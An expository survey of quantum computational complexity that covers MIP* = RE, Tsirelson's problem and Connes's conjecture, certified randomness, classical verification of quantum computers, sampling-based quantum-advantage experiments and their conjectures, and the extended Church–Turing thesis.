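The main tool in "MIP* = RE" converts a game whose verifier takes about N = 2ⁿ steps into an equivalent one whose verifier takes only polynomially many steps in n.

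1. The verifier stops sending long questions. Short questions make the provers show, by self-testing, that they share a polynomial number of entangled pairs in N. Measuring the pairs gives them a common random string, from which they compute their own questions.
2. Neither prover should learn the other's question. For the qubits that would reveal it, the verifier demands a measurement after a Hadamard gate, which makes the result of a direct measurement unrecoverable.
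3. The answers are still too long to read. The provers therefore encode a proof that the original verifier would have accepted them, in a form that the new verifier can check by reading a few short pieces.
4. These steps make an unwinnable game easier to win. Playing many modified copies at once brings the chance of winning back down to 1/2 or less.

If the provers can win the original game with certainty, or with probability as close to certainty as they like, they can do the same in the compressed game. If they can win the original at most half the time, that limit also holds for the compressed game. Natarajan and Wright could compress only once, because the questions in their compressed game followed a more complicated pattern than their method could handle. Ji and colleagues found a family of question patterns that compression preserves, so they could compress a game repeatedly without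 limit.

To encode the halting problem, "MIP* = RE" defines a game for each number n. The verifier runs the program for n steps and accepts if the program stops. Otherwise the verifier plays the compressed version of game 2ⁿ, which has the same rules. A standard theorem of computability theory allows a procedure to refer to its own description like this. Starting from game 1, the chain runs through games 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 to game 2^65,536. If the program stops after a million steps, the provers can win that last game with certainty, so by compression they can win all the earlier ones with certainty too.

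If the program never stops, the chain never ends. Compression ensures that winning a game more than half the time takes at least as much entanglement as winning the next one. The minimum entanglement required also grows along the chain, so the provers would need more than any finite amount and can win no more than half the time. With the provers' help, a verifier running in time polynomial in the length of the program's description can therefore tell halting programs from the rest, which no algorithm can do alone.

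The protocol's consequences have been in mathematics. Nobody will use it to check programs, because the honest provers need resources that grow with the program's running time, which has no computable limit.

### Tsirelson's problem and Connes's conjecture

Physicists can describe two separated laboratories in two ways. In the first, each laboratory has its own quantum system, which finite systems can approximate. In the second, both laboratories act on one shared system, and the order of Alice's and Bob's measurements must make no difference. Tsirelson at first asserted that the two descriptions allow the same correlations, up to arbitrarily small errors. Others noticed that this was not obvious, and the question became known as Tsirelson's problem.

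If the descriptions agreed, an algorithm could calculate the best chance of winning any game. It would alternate between searching finite strategies, which gives better and better lower limits, and solving a sequence of optimization problems, which gives upper limits for the shared-system description. Miguel Navascués, Stefano Pironio and Antonio Acín published these problems in 2008. The limits would meet, and the algorithm could decide the halting problem. Since no algorithm can do this, the descriptions differ.

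Ji and colleagues also constructed a game on which separate systems and a shared system differ. They applied their method to a program that examines its own game and stops if it proves that shared-system strategies cannot win with certainty. If the program stopped, separate systems could win with certainty, or come arbitrarily close, and so could a shared system, which would contradict what the program had proved. The program therefore runs forever, which means that separate systems win at most half the time, while a shared system wins with certainty. Ji and colleagues believed that 10²⁰ questions and answers would be more than enough for such a game, but did not calculate the number. *An Explicit Counterexample to Tsirelson's Problem via a Linear System Game* (Gao, Yu and Zhi, October 2026) gave such a game based on parity equations, with a complete description that a computer can generate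 and store.

In 1976 Alain Connes posed a question about operator algebras, whose elements are infinite-dimensional versions of matrices. Some of these algebras have a trace, an analogue of the average of a matrix's diagonal entries. Connes asked, in effect, whether finite matrices can always approximate finitely many elements of such an algebra, so that each product of the matrices has nearly the same trace as the corresponding product of elements. Tobias Fritz and, independently, Marius Junge and colleagues had shown that a "yes" would imply that Tsirelson's two descriptions agree. MIP* = RE showed that they differ, so the answer is no, though the proof did not provide an explicit algebra for which the approximation fails.

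Lin (2025), in *MIPco=coRE*, extended the result to provers with a shared system, proving that they can establish "yes" answers for exactly the problems whose "no" answers a program can confirm. MIP* = RE had left open whether the failure already occurs for algebras that come from groups. Alekseev, Liu and Thom (September 2026), in *Spectral gap, internality of relative commutants, and non-hyperlinear groups*, proved that it does by showing that there is a group whose multiplication cannot be approximated by finite unitary matrices.

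### An error in the foundations

The proof posted in January 2020 contained a mistake inherited from a 2016 paper by Vidick. The mistake concerned the low-degree test, which checks whether a prover's answers all come from one polynomial of low degree. The verifier asks one prover for the value at a random point and the other for the whole polynomial on a random plane through that point, then checks that the two answers agree at that point. Vidick had argued that provers who nearly always pass must be using such a polynomial, even if they share entanglement.

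The argument adds one variable at a time, and small errors build up. Vidick's proof reset the error after each variable. As Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantum soundness of the classical low individual degree test*, each reset could require further resets with larger errors, until the argument no longer applied. In September 2020 they replaced the test with one that limits the degree in each variable separately and whose questions are mainly about lines parallel to the axes.

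This test is weaker. Suppose a polynomial in 100 variables exceeds the allowed degree in only one of them. Provers who use it fail only when the verifier asks about a line in that variable's direction, so they pass at least 99% of the axis-parallel checks. The test is therefore informative only if the failure rate is well below 1 divided by the number of variables. The proof of MIP* = RE works despite this limit, but results about much smaller games could not.

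| Result that used the faulty analysis | After the 2020 repair |
|---|---|
| MIP* = RE | Proved again |
| Natarajan and Wright's doubly exponential proofs | Proved again |
| Self-test for exponentially many entangled pairs | Proved again |
| NP-hardness of approximating the value of small entangled games | Left open |
| A version of the quantum PCP conjecture for games | Left open |

The last row refers to a theorem in *Low-degree testing for quantum states* (Natarajan and Vidick, 2018). It would have shown that roughly estimating the chance of winning certain small games is as hard as any problem in QMA, under randomized reductions.

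In October 2026, Fu, Yu and Zhao proved in *Quantum Soundness of a Total-Degree Line-versus-Point Test* that a test of the total degree also works against entangled provers. Their bound still gets worse as the number of variables grows, so it does not close the gap. It also contains the failure rate raised to the power 1/40,000. For that factor to be as small as 1/10, the provers could fail only once in 10^40,000 attempts. *The Low-Individual-Degree Test Without the Diagonal-Lines Test Is Not Quantum-Sound* (2026) shows that the repaired test is not sound against entangled provers without its checks along slanted lines, which Ji and colleagues had hoped to remove.

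The main theorem now has a complete proof in Lean, which its authors wrote using language models and registered in October 2026. This gives the theorem stronger support than a second careful reading could. The proof builds on an earlier Lean proof that the repaired test is sound.

### Certified randomness

Self-testing is useful long before anyone has a large quantum computer. If Alice's and Bob's answers were fixed in advance, they could win at most 75% of the time. A higher score therefore proves that their answers were partly unpredictable, even to the manufacturer of the devices, provided that the devices do not communicate during a round and the questions are independent of them. At a score of 80%, an outsider who knows the question can guess Alice's answer correctly at most about 87% of the time. At the quantum limit, the outsider can do no better than random guessing.

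Stefano Pironio and colleagues tested this in 2010 with two ions about a metre apart, and obtained 42 certified random bits from 3,016 rounds. Experiments in 2015 closed the main loopholes in such tests simultaneously, and in 2018 a group at NIST extracted 1,024 random bits from entangled photons. In 2025 NIST and the University of Colorado described a public service that issues 512 bits at a time and succeeded in 7,434 of its first 7,454 attempts.

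Certifying random bits from a quantum circuit requires only one device but relies on assumptions about what is hard to compute. The Bell test needs no such assumptions, so better algorithms, including the attacks on cryptography disclosed in December 2026, cannot weaken its guarantee that the bits were unpredictable.

### Checking a quantum computer with an ordinary one

In 2013 Ben Reichardt, Falk Unger and Umesh Vazirani used the CHSH game to let an ordinary computer direct and check two entangled quantum computers that cannot communicate. Their method does not work for a customer who rents only one machine over the internet. In 2018 Urmila Mahadev used cryptography to remove the need for a second machine.

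Mahadev's protocol starts from Kitaev's history state, which records a whole computation and has low energy only if the result is right. With suitable energy terms, checking the state requires only measuring each qubit either directly or after a Hadamard gate. The difficulty is getting an untrusted machine to perform these measurements correctly.

1. For each qubit, the verifier sends a function whose input is a bit and a string. In one version, the output determines the bit. In the other, every output comes from exactly two inputs, one with the bit 0 and one with the bit 1. Only the verifier, who has a secret key, can tell the versions apart.
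2. The quantum computer evaluates the function on its qubit and a superposition of strings, measures the output and reports it. This commits the machine to a state.
3. In some rounds the verifier asks for an input that gives the reported output, and checks it.
4. In the other rounds the machine applies Hadamard gates to everything it has left, measures and reports the results. If the output determines the bit, the verifier uses the key to read off a direct measurement. If it does not, the key and the reported results together give the measurement after a Hadamard gate.

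The verifier hides the type of measurement it has chosen, so the machine cannot adapt its answers to that type. The proof relies on the unproved assumption that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve the kind of noisy linear equations that protect NIST's ML-KEM standard. An efficient quantum algorithm for these equations would let a machine cheat.

The verifier needs no quantum equipment, but the machine must do the original computation and also compute the functions in superposition. Experimenters have used trapped ions to run simpler tests based on the same idea, at sizes that an ordinary computer can easily simulate.

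Nobody knows whether a single efficient quantum computer can convince an ordinary verifier without any cryptographic assumption. Every problem in BQP has an interactive proof because BQP lies inside PSPACE, but the known proofs require a prover far more powerful than a quantum computer. Tal's *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026) uses Forrelation to construct a black box relative to which some problems in BQP have no classical interactive proof, however powerful the prover. A protocol without a cryptographic assumption will therefore need non-relativizing methods, and Tal suggests this may partly explain why nobody has found one. In November 2026, Oral and Podder extended the black-box result to quantum algorithms that never err.

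## Sampling experiments and the conjectures behind them

Mahadev's protocol needs a quantum computer that runs long circuits almost without error. Around 2010, theorists began looking for a much easier task that a small, faulty device could perform but that, under an assumption they already trusted, an ordinary computer could not. Factoring was too demanding. *How many qubits are needed for quantum computational supremacy?* (Dalzell, Harrow and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate of more than 2,000 qubits and about 10¹¹ gates for a 1,024-bit number. Factoring's hardness also has no wider theory behind it, because a fast classical factoring algorithm would contradict nothing else that complexity theorists believe.

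Researchers turned to sampling tasks, in which a sampler must output random strings, each with the right probability. Any quantum circuit defines such a task, including circuits too simple to factor integers.

### IQP circuits

In 2008, Dan Shepherd and Michael Bremner described one simple family of quantum circuits, called IQP for "instantaneous quantum polynomial time". An IQP circuit applies a Hadamard gate to every qubit, then gates that change only the phases of amplitudes, then another Hadamard gate to every qubit. The name includes "instantaneous" because the middle gates can act in any order.

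If the middle gates only flip signs, and each acts on at most three qubits, the circuit corresponds to a polynomial f evaluated modulo 2. For example, a gate that flips the sign when bits 1 and 2 are both 1 contributes the term z₁z₂. The final amplitude for 00…0 is the number of inputs where f is 0, minus the number where f is 1, divided by 2ⁿ. Dalzell and colleagues use the example z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, which is 0 on three of the eight inputs and 1 on the other five. The amplitude is (3 − 5)/8 = −1/4, so the circuit outputs 000 with probability 1/16.

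Counting the zeros of such polynomials is #P-complete. In 2010 Bremner, Richard Jozsa and Shepherd proved that if a classical program could efficiently sample from the exact output distribution of every IQP circuit, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

### BosonSampling step by step

Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov proposed an optical sampling experiment, BosonSampling, in *The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* (2010). In it, n identical photons enter a network of beam splitters, and detectors record where they come out. The photons never interact, and the network has no logic gates.

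Their hardness proof uses the permanent of a matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half the products, and those signs make it easy to compute. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-complete even when every entry is 0 or 1.

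1. **Output probabilities are squared permanents.** A matrix lists the amplitude for one photon to go from each entrance to each exit. The photons are identical, so the amplitude for a set of exits is the sum over all ways of assigning photons to exits, which is a permanent. With two photons and an even beam splitter, the entries are 1/√2, 1/√2, 1/√2 and −1/√2. The permanent is −1/2 + 1/2 = 0, so the photons never leave by different exits.
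2. **Any matrix can appear.** If A is an n × n matrix, a small enough multiple of it fits into one corner of the matrix for a network with 2n entrances. One output then has a probability proportional to the squared permanent of A.
3. **Even a rough estimate of that square is #P-hard.** Subtracting r from the top-left entry lowers the permanent by r times the permanent of the smaller matrix left after deleting the first row and column. A program that estimates squared permanents to within a constant factor can home in on the r that makes the result zero. For the matrix with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, that happens at r = 2.5. The smaller matrix is just 4, so the permanent is 2.5 × 4 = 10. Larger matrices need one such search per row.
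4. **A classical sampler would make the estimate easier.** Its probability of printing a given output is the fraction of its coin-flip sequences that lead there. Larry Stockmeyer showed how to estimate such a fraction with random choices and an oracle for NP. Each random parity condition removes about half the sequences, and the oracle reports whether any survive. If the last ones disappear after about 40 conditions, there were roughly 2⁴⁰. Counting lists of 100 sequences instead of single ones reduces an error of a factor of 2 to 0.7%.
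5. **The hierarchy would collapse.** Stockmeyer's method lies in the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. Seinosuke Toda had proved that a #P counter can solve every problem in the hierarchy, so the third level would contain all the others.

Stockmeyer's method cannot estimate the optical network's own probabilities, because a quantum process has no coin flips to count. Running the network doesn't reveal permanents either, because an experimenter would almost never see the same output twice and so couldn't estimate its probability. Thirty photons in 900 channels, for example, have about 10⁵⁶ possible outputs.

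### The conjectures that approximate sampling needs

The proof covers samplers that produce every output with exactly the right probability or within a small percentage of it. Real devices are less accurate, so theorists want to rule out classical programs with a small additive error, meaning that the errors in all the probabilities add up to at most some constant ε. Such a program could be completely wrong about the one output that encodes a hard problem.

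Aaronson and Arkhipov addressed this by hiding that output. In an IQP circuit, adding the term zᵢ to the polynomial has the same effect as flipping bit i of the output, so each of the 2ⁿ output strings corresponds to a different polynomial. A program without information about which string matters cannot concentrate its errors there. The photon version hides a matrix of random Gaussian entries as a small block of the matrix describing a much larger random network.

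With hiding, a sampler may fail on some matrices, so the argument needs the Permanent-of-Gaussians Conjecture, which is that estimating the squared permanent is #P-hard for most Gaussian matrices instead of just the worst ones. A second conjecture, anticoncentration, is that the probabilities of most outputs are not so small that the permitted error swamps them. Theorists have proved anticoncentration for IQP and random circuits, but it was a conjecture in the original BosonSampling argument. The hardness arguments for all three families depend on an unproved conjecture about average-case hardness.

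For exact permanents, the average case is provably as hard as the worst case. If A is again the matrix with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, and R is a random matrix, here with rows 2, 0 and 1, 5, then the permanent of A + tR is the polynomial 10 + 15t + 10t². Its values at t = 1, 2 and 3 are 35, 80 and 145, and they determine its value at t = 0, the permanent of A, which is 3 × 35 − 3 × 80 + 145 = 10. When the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, each of the three matrices A + tR is uniformly random, so a program that works on most matrices can be used to find the permanent of A.

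The reduction fails when the values are approximate. An error of 1 in each of the three values can change the answer by 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, and for a 20 × 20 matrix the same calculation can multiply errors by about two million. *Exponential improvements to the average-case hardness of BosonSampling* (Bouland, Datta and colleagues, 2024) came close to the accuracy that sampling needs. Its theorem requires estimates more accurate than a typical output probability by a factor of about e^(n^δ), for any positive δ, while the conjecture allows only a power of n. The paper also proves, without assuming the conjecture, that the hierarchy would collapse if a sampler had small percentage errors and failed on only an exponentially small share of networks.

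The hardness evidence also assumed at least about n² channels for n photons, so that photons would rarely share a channel, but experiments used a number proportional to n. *Complexity-theoretic foundations of BosonSampling with a linear number of modes* (2023) extended the evidence to this smaller number of channels, but the same average-case gap remained.

### What the cross-entropy score measures

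Superconducting chips run gates more easily than photon networks do, so Google's group proposed sampling from circuits with randomly chosen gates. In 2018 Adam Bouland, Bill Fefferman, Chinmay Nirkhe and Umesh Vazirani proved that computing the output probabilities of these circuits exactly is #P-hard on average. This gave random circuit sampling much the same theoretical support as BosonSampling.

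To test a chip, the experimenters collect strings, calculate the ideal probability p(x) of each on an ordinary computer, and compute the linear cross-entropy score:

score = 2ⁿ × (the average of p(x) over the strings the chip printed) − 1.

Kuperberg (2019), in *Archimedes’ other principle and quantum supremacy*, explains why the ideal probabilities follow an exponential curve, with many small values and few large ones. About 37% of strings have more than the average probability of 1/2ⁿ. A perfect device prints one of these strings 74% of the time, and the average p(x) of all the strings it prints is 2/2ⁿ, so it scores 1. A device that picks strings uniformly at random prints one of them 37% of the time and scores 0. If a device works perfectly in a fraction F of its runs and prints uniformly random strings in the rest, its score is F.

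A faulty chip can score higher than this suggests. If a chip consists of two halves that never interact, its total score is (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂) − 1, where s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the halves. The total is 3 if both halves work, and still 1 if one half outputs pure noise, even though the chip then almost never produces the right state.

### Google's 2019 experiment

Google's Sycamore chip ran random circuits with 53 qubits and 20 layers of two-qubit gates. It produced a million strings in 200 seconds, and Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to do as well. For the largest circuits, the score was about 0.002. A chip with that score outputs a string with above-average ideal probability 36.86% of the time, compared with 36.79% for uniformly random guessing. The statistical error with N strings is about 1/√N, so the 30 million strings that Google collected were enough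 to distinguish the signal from noise. Nobody could compute the ideal probabilities for these circuits in 2019, so Google inferred the score from simplified versions that supercomputers could handle.

The theorems about additive error do not apply to a device as noisy as Sycamore. When the ideal probabilities follow the exponential curve, uniform noise has an additive error of 0.736, and Sycamore's error was about 0.734. One theorem in Dalzell and colleagues' paper requires an error below 1/720, or about 0.0014. *Quantum Sampling Problems, BosonSampling and Quantum Supremacy* (2017) had already suggested that an unambiguous demonstration might need error correction.

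Within days of Google's 10,000-year estimate, researchers at IBM argued that a supercomputer could finish the task in two and a half days by storing all 2⁵³ amplitudes, about 72 petabytes at 8 bytes each, on its hard disks. Other groups treated the circuit as a network of small tables, one for each gate, and searched for orders of multiplication that needed less computation. They also had to match only the chip's low accuracy, about 1/500, which a program can reach by adding up one path in 500. Google's estimate had included this saving but assumed a slower method.

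In 2021 Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang produced a million independent samples in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors, with a fidelity of about 0.0037, higher than Sycamore's. In 2024 another Chinese group used 1,432 graphics processors to sample seven times faster than the chip. The estimate of the classical running time was wrong because it assumed that the best known simulation method was nearly the best possible. The hardness theorems concern how the computation needed grows with the size of the circuit, so these simulations did not test them.

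### XQUATH and the effect of noise

Additive-error theorems could not support the experiment, so theorists looked for a conjecture about the score itself. Aaronson and Lijie Chen had already proposed QUATH, the conjecture that no efficient program can do even about 1/2ⁿ better than guessing at deciding whether a random circuit's probability of outputting 00…0 is above or below the median.

In 2019 Aaronson and Sam Gunn adapted an earlier conjecture, QUATH, into XQUATH. Without looking at a random n-qubit circuit, anyone can estimate that it outputs 00…0 with probability 1/2ⁿ. XQUATH is the conjecture that no efficient classical program can reduce the mean squared error of that estimate by more than about one part in 2ⁿ. Aaronson and Gunn proved that if XQUATH is true, no efficient classical program can score noticeably above 0 on the linear cross-entropy benchmark.

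In 2021 Xun Gao and colleagues cut circuits into pieces by leaving out some of the gates between them, then simulated each piece exactly. One graphics processor took about two seconds to reach 2% to 12% of the scores from the Google and Chinese experiments. The attack exploits the weakness in the two-halves example, because simulating any part of the chip well raises the score.

The work also disproved XQUATH for circuits whose depth grows more slowly than the number of qubits. A program can improve its estimate of the output probability by following one contribution to it through the whole circuit. The improvement shrinks exponentially with depth, but for these shallow circuits it is still far more than one part in 2ⁿ. Aaronson and Gunn's reduction remains correct, but it doesn't establish hardness for these circuits because its premise is false for them. The attack does not disprove the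 conjecture for deeper circuits.

In 2022 Dorit Aharonov, Xun Gao, Zeph Landau, Yunchao Liu and Umesh Vazirani gave a polynomial-time classical algorithm for sampling from noisy random circuits. It writes the state of the qubits as a combination of patterns that label each qubit with one of three kinds of measurement or "none". A path is a sequence of patterns, one for each layer. Noise of strength γ multiplies a path's contribution by 1 − γ for every label other than "none". With γ = 0.01, a path with 500 such labels keeps less than 1% of its original size. The algorithm adds up only the paths with few such labels, and the random gates ensure that the omitted paths rarely reinforce each other.

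The theorem assumes that the gates are random, that the circuit is deep enough for anticoncentration, and that noise affects every qubit at the same constant rate as the machine grows. If engineers could make the noise fall as they added qubits, the algorithm would no longer be efficient. The mathematician Gil Kalai argues that they cannot reduce noise enough. For machines with constant noise, the algorithm rules out random circuit sampling as a lasting exponential advantage. But the exponent in its running time grows like 1/γ, where γ is the noise rate, so 1% noise gives an exponent on the order of 100, which makes the algorithm useless for simulating any actual chip.

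### Larger runs and outputs that can be checked

Hardware groups responded with bigger circuits and better gates. Google reported in December 2024 that its Willow chip took less than five minutes for a sampling task that would take a supercomputer 10²⁵ years. In 2025 a group in Hefei ran a circuit with 83 qubits and 32 layers on its Zuchongzhi 3.0 chip, and estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 6.4 billion years for the same task. Quantinuum's 98-ion Helios also ran random circuits beyond the reach of known simulations, with much higher fidelity. All these comparisons assume known classical methods, as the 2019 estimate did.

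Photon experiments followed a similar course. Most used Gaussian BosonSampling, which starts with squeezed light instead of single photons and replaces the permanent with a related quantity. Early experiments lost many photons. In 2023 Changhun Oh and colleagues found a classical algorithm that exploited those losses and matched the ideal distribution better than the experiments did. In 2025 the Hefei group detected up to 3,050 photons in 8,176 channels and estimated that simulating the experiment with Oh's approach would take more than 10⁴² years.

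Larger experiments are harder to check, since the cross-entropy score requires the ideal probabilities. Shepherd and Bremner had tried to avoid computing these in 2008 by hiding a secret string in an IQP circuit. A quantum computer's outputs share an even number of 1s with the secret 85.4% of the time, compared with 75% for the best classical strategy they knew. In 2019 Gregory Kahanamoku-Meyer found a fast way to extract the secret from the circuit's description, after which an ordinary program could produce strings that passed. The attack didn't contradict the theorem about sampling from IQP circuits, because passing the test is much easier than sampling.

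In October 2025 Google used 65 qubits of its Willow processor to measure how a disturbance spreads through a circuit and partly returns when the circuit runs backwards. The result is a number that another quantum computer could reproduce. Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need about 13,000 times as long as Willow to calculate it.

The IBM and Chicago experiment of July 2026 kept sampling as its task but used circuits with built-in error detection. TechSpot's *Researchers claim a major quantum computing breakthrough* (2026) reports that it used 70 logical qubits, 2,415 logical two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, the gates that make this kind of circuit hard to simulate. The experiment ran for about 15 minutes. The group can estimate the fidelity from the detected errors, without calculating any output probabilities. The classical simulation that overturned the group's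 first estimate of difficulty does not invalidate this method.

### Random bits from a single chip

In 2018 Aaronson proposed using sampling to generate random numbers that a distrustful customer can verify. The customer sends freshly chosen circuits to a quantum computer and demands an answer to each within seconds. Later, the customer spends much longer calculating the cross-entropy score for some of the answers. A classical computer posing as a quantum one would not have had time to score well. A quantum computer could score well, but only with outputs that nobody could have predicted, assuming that a certain problem about random circuits is hard even for quantum computers.

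Researchers from JPMorganChase, Quantinuum and several other institutions carried out the protocol in 2025 on a 56-qubit ion machine. They collected 30,010 strings, averaging about two seconds each, and scored 0.32. Checking the score took several supercomputers with a combined speed of 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Assuming an adversary with limited computing power, the group certified 71,313 bits of randomness, about 4% of the bits it received.

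The protocol has to use circuits that a supercomputer can simulate eventually, but not in two seconds. A faster simulation method would narrow the range of suitable circuits, and the certificate depends on estimates of what an adversary's computers can do.

### How many qubits are enough?

We cannot work out how large an experiment must be just by assuming that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. Dalzell and colleagues point out that this assumption is consistent with a simulation that takes n^(log log log log n) steps, which is not polynomial but would be fast in practice. Many people had expected 20 to 30 photons to be enough for a clear quantum advantage, until Alex Neville and colleagues simulated 30 on a laptop in half an hour.

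To get numbers, Dalzell and colleagues assumed exact minimum running times for three problems:

| Conjecture | Problem | Assumed minimum | Size of experiment with 500 gates or optical elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| poly3-NSETH(1/2) | Does a degree-3 polynomial take the values 0 and 1 unequally often? | 2^(n/2 − 1) steps | 208 qubits (IQP) |
| poly3-ave-SBSETH(1/2) | For most such polynomials, is the imbalance large or small? | 2^(n/2 − 1) steps | 208 qubits (IQP), even with additive error |
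| per-int-NSETH(0.999) | Is the permanent of an n × n integer matrix different from zero? | 2^(0.999n − 1) steps | 98 photons |

The minimums apply even to programs that may guess. Such a program could guess a classical sampler's coin flips and accept if the sampler then prints the chosen output, which can happen only if that output has a nonzero probability.

A computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second completes about 3 × 10²⁷ steps in a century. Under the first conjecture, simulating the full circuit on 208 qubits takes 2¹⁰³ steps, or about 10³¹, but that circuit can have 1.5 million gates. Dalzell and colleagues assumed that simulation time is proportional to the number of gates, so a circuit with 500 gates would take 1/3,000 as long, or about a century.

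In October 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which resembles these conjectures. Under ETH, 3-SAT (satisfiability with three variables per clause) takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time as roughly 2^(n log log n/√(log n)), for any fixed number of variables per clause. Because this exponent grows more slowly than any constant times n and the algorithm also counts solutions, the result also refutes the stronger hypothesis SETH, the counting versions of both, and NSETH, a version for programs that guess.

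None of the conjectures in the table is on that list. Dalzell and colleagues could not derive them from ETH or its relatives. As supporting evidence, they proved that ETH implies an exponential lower bound, with some unspecified constant, for ordinary programs on the polynomial problem. That theorem is still correct, but ETH is false, so the theorem no longer supports the conjectures. Other researchers had based a lower bound for computing the output probabilities of quantum circuits directly on SETH, which is also false. Dalzell and colleagues' black-box bound does not depend on ETH. Under that bound, a program that can only evaluate the polynomial must do so at more than half of all inputs, even if it guesses.

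The new algorithm doesn't refute the conjectures in the table either. Using it on a polynomial requires writing the polynomial as a formula with short clauses, which adds about one variable per term to keep a running total. A polynomial with 208 variables and 1.5 million terms becomes a formula with about 1.5 million variables, and any saving disappears. The straightforward translation of a permanent has a similar problem, because it needs a variable for each of the n² entries. The algorithm also doesn't refute similar conjectures about general Boolean circuits in *Fine-grained quantum computational supremacy* (2019), because translating a circuit adds a variable for each gate.

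The disproof does undermine the assumption behind the 500-gate figures. If a circuit has only a few gates per qubit, the translation adds only a few variables per qubit, so the algorithm can compute output probabilities in less than exponential time. A known method converts such calculations into samples, so sampling from these circuits also takes less than exponential time. This contradicts the conjecture and the proportionality assumption, which together require the time to grow exponentially with the number of qubits.

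This matters only for extremely large circuits. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. It would save no steps in simulating 208 qubits, so the estimates still stand as practical guesses, though with less theory to support them.

The BosonSampling theorem assumes only that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, which is a stronger form of P ≠ NP. The ETH algorithm is far too slow to threaten that assumption. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports lowering his estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the disproof, then raising it to 96% when Valiant's VP ≠ VNP conjecture was proved in November.

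### Why VP ≠ VNP does not settle the permanent conjectures

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026. This means that no polynomial-size algebraic circuit computes the permanent of an n × n matrix. Such a circuit starts with the matrix entries and constants, and only adds and multiplies. Anthropic proved the better bound, that the circuit needs at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c > 0.

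BosonSampling needs a different kind of statement because a simulator is an ordinary program, and the theorem does not cover programs that can inspect the digits of their input, branch and round numbers. The theorem also concerns formulas that give the exact permanent of every matrix, while a simulator could succeed with rough estimates for most Gaussian matrices. Approximating a permanent can be much easier than computing it exactly. For matrices with no negative entries, exact computation is #P-hard, but Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomized algorithm that approximates the permanent in polynomial time.

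The bound is also too weak to support Dalzell and colleagues' estimate of 98 photons. If the unspecified constant is 1, the bound is about 2,000 operations for a 98 × 98 matrix, fewer than are needed to read its 9,604 entries. Their conjecture requires about 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations.

The Permanent-of-Gaussians Conjecture says that a good estimator for the permanents of random matrices could be used to solve every #P problem. Proving it requires a reduction that tolerates larger errors than the one Bouland and colleagues found. Even a much larger lower bound for computing permanents exactly would not prove the conjecture.

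## The extended Church–Turing thesis and the sceptics of quantum computing

Researchers run sampling experiments partly to test the extended Church–Turing thesis, a claim about physics. The thesis holds that a classical randomized computer can efficiently simulate every physically realizable computer, meaning that if the simulated computer takes T steps, the classical one takes at most some fixed power of T.

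### What would refute the thesis

The original Church–Turing thesis, from 1936, holds that a Turing machine can calculate the same things as a person following fixed rules with pencil and paper, as Cuffaro explains in *Universality, Invariance, and the Foundations of Computational Complexity*. Quantum computers do not threaten the thesis, because it does not concern speed and an ordinary computer can simulate them if it has enough time.

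The extended thesis is false if BQP contains problems outside BPP and engineers can build reliable quantum computers of any size. Both conditions are necessary for this argument. If nobody can build the machines, BQP ≠ BPP would apply only to a hypothetical device, and if BQP equals BPP, an ordinary computer can efficiently solve the same yes-or-no problems as a quantum computer.

Shor's factoring algorithm implies that either the extended Church–Turing thesis, quantum physics or our picture of computational complexity is false, as Teloni (2014) explains in *An introduction to Quantum Complexity*. Our picture of complexity would be false if, for instance, ordinary computers could factor integers in polynomial time.

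Inventors had proposed physical short-cuts before, but each turned out to need exponential resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Computing* gives several examples. A test tube of DNA can try all solutions to an NP-complete problem at once, but it needs a molecule for each candidate, or about 10³⁰ molecules for 100 yes-or-no variables. A device made of rods and balls seemed to solve another NP-complete problem instantly, until someone counted the delays that build up in the rods. A classical device for factoring needed exponentially increasing precision. Bernstein and Vazirani showed that quantum computers avoid this last problem, because a computation with T gates needs only about log T digits of accuracy.

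### Whether complexity theory depended on it

Bernstein and Vazirani wrote that complexity theory rests on the extended thesis, and that quantum computers therefore force theorists to re-examine the theory's foundations. Under the thesis, all reasonable machines are equally fast, up to a polynomial, so "efficient" means the same thing for all of them. Without the thesis, the meaning of "efficient" seems to depend on the machine.

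Cuffaro disagrees. A complexity class is a set of problems, and whether P equals NP is a clear question regardless of what other machines can do. Theorists were comparing machines of different speeds from the start. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed that extra tapes can make a Turing machine quadratically faster. Lance Fortnow made a similar point in 2006. He wrote that the purpose of complexity theory is to compare different notions of efficient computation, and that quantum computing fits into it well.

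Theorists had also used the word "reasonable" to protect the thesis from counterexamples. In 1974 they found that a computer able to multiply numbers of any length in one step was as powerful as a massively parallel machine. They kept the thesis by no longer calling that computer reasonable. It would be hard to dismiss a quantum computer running in a laboratory in the same way.

In Cuffaro's view, the field depends on the practical convention that polynomial time is efficient. This can give odd results. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient and one that takes 2^(n/1000) does not, although the second is faster for inputs of up to about 25 million bits. Theorists keep the convention because such running times are rare. They can give up the extended thesis more easily, and they simply added BQP to their list of classes.

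### Decoherence and the threshold theorem

According to a column in Communications of the ACM, most sceptics agree that quantum computers would be exponentially faster in theory, but deny that anyone can build ones that scale.

The sceptics' earliest objection was decoherence. If a stray photon responds differently to a qubit's 0 and 1, it has in effect measured the qubit, and the paths for 0 and 1 can no longer interfere. In 1995 William Unruh calculated that a computation must finish within a time set by the temperature unless the computer is much better isolated from its surroundings. At a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, that time is less than a nanosecond.

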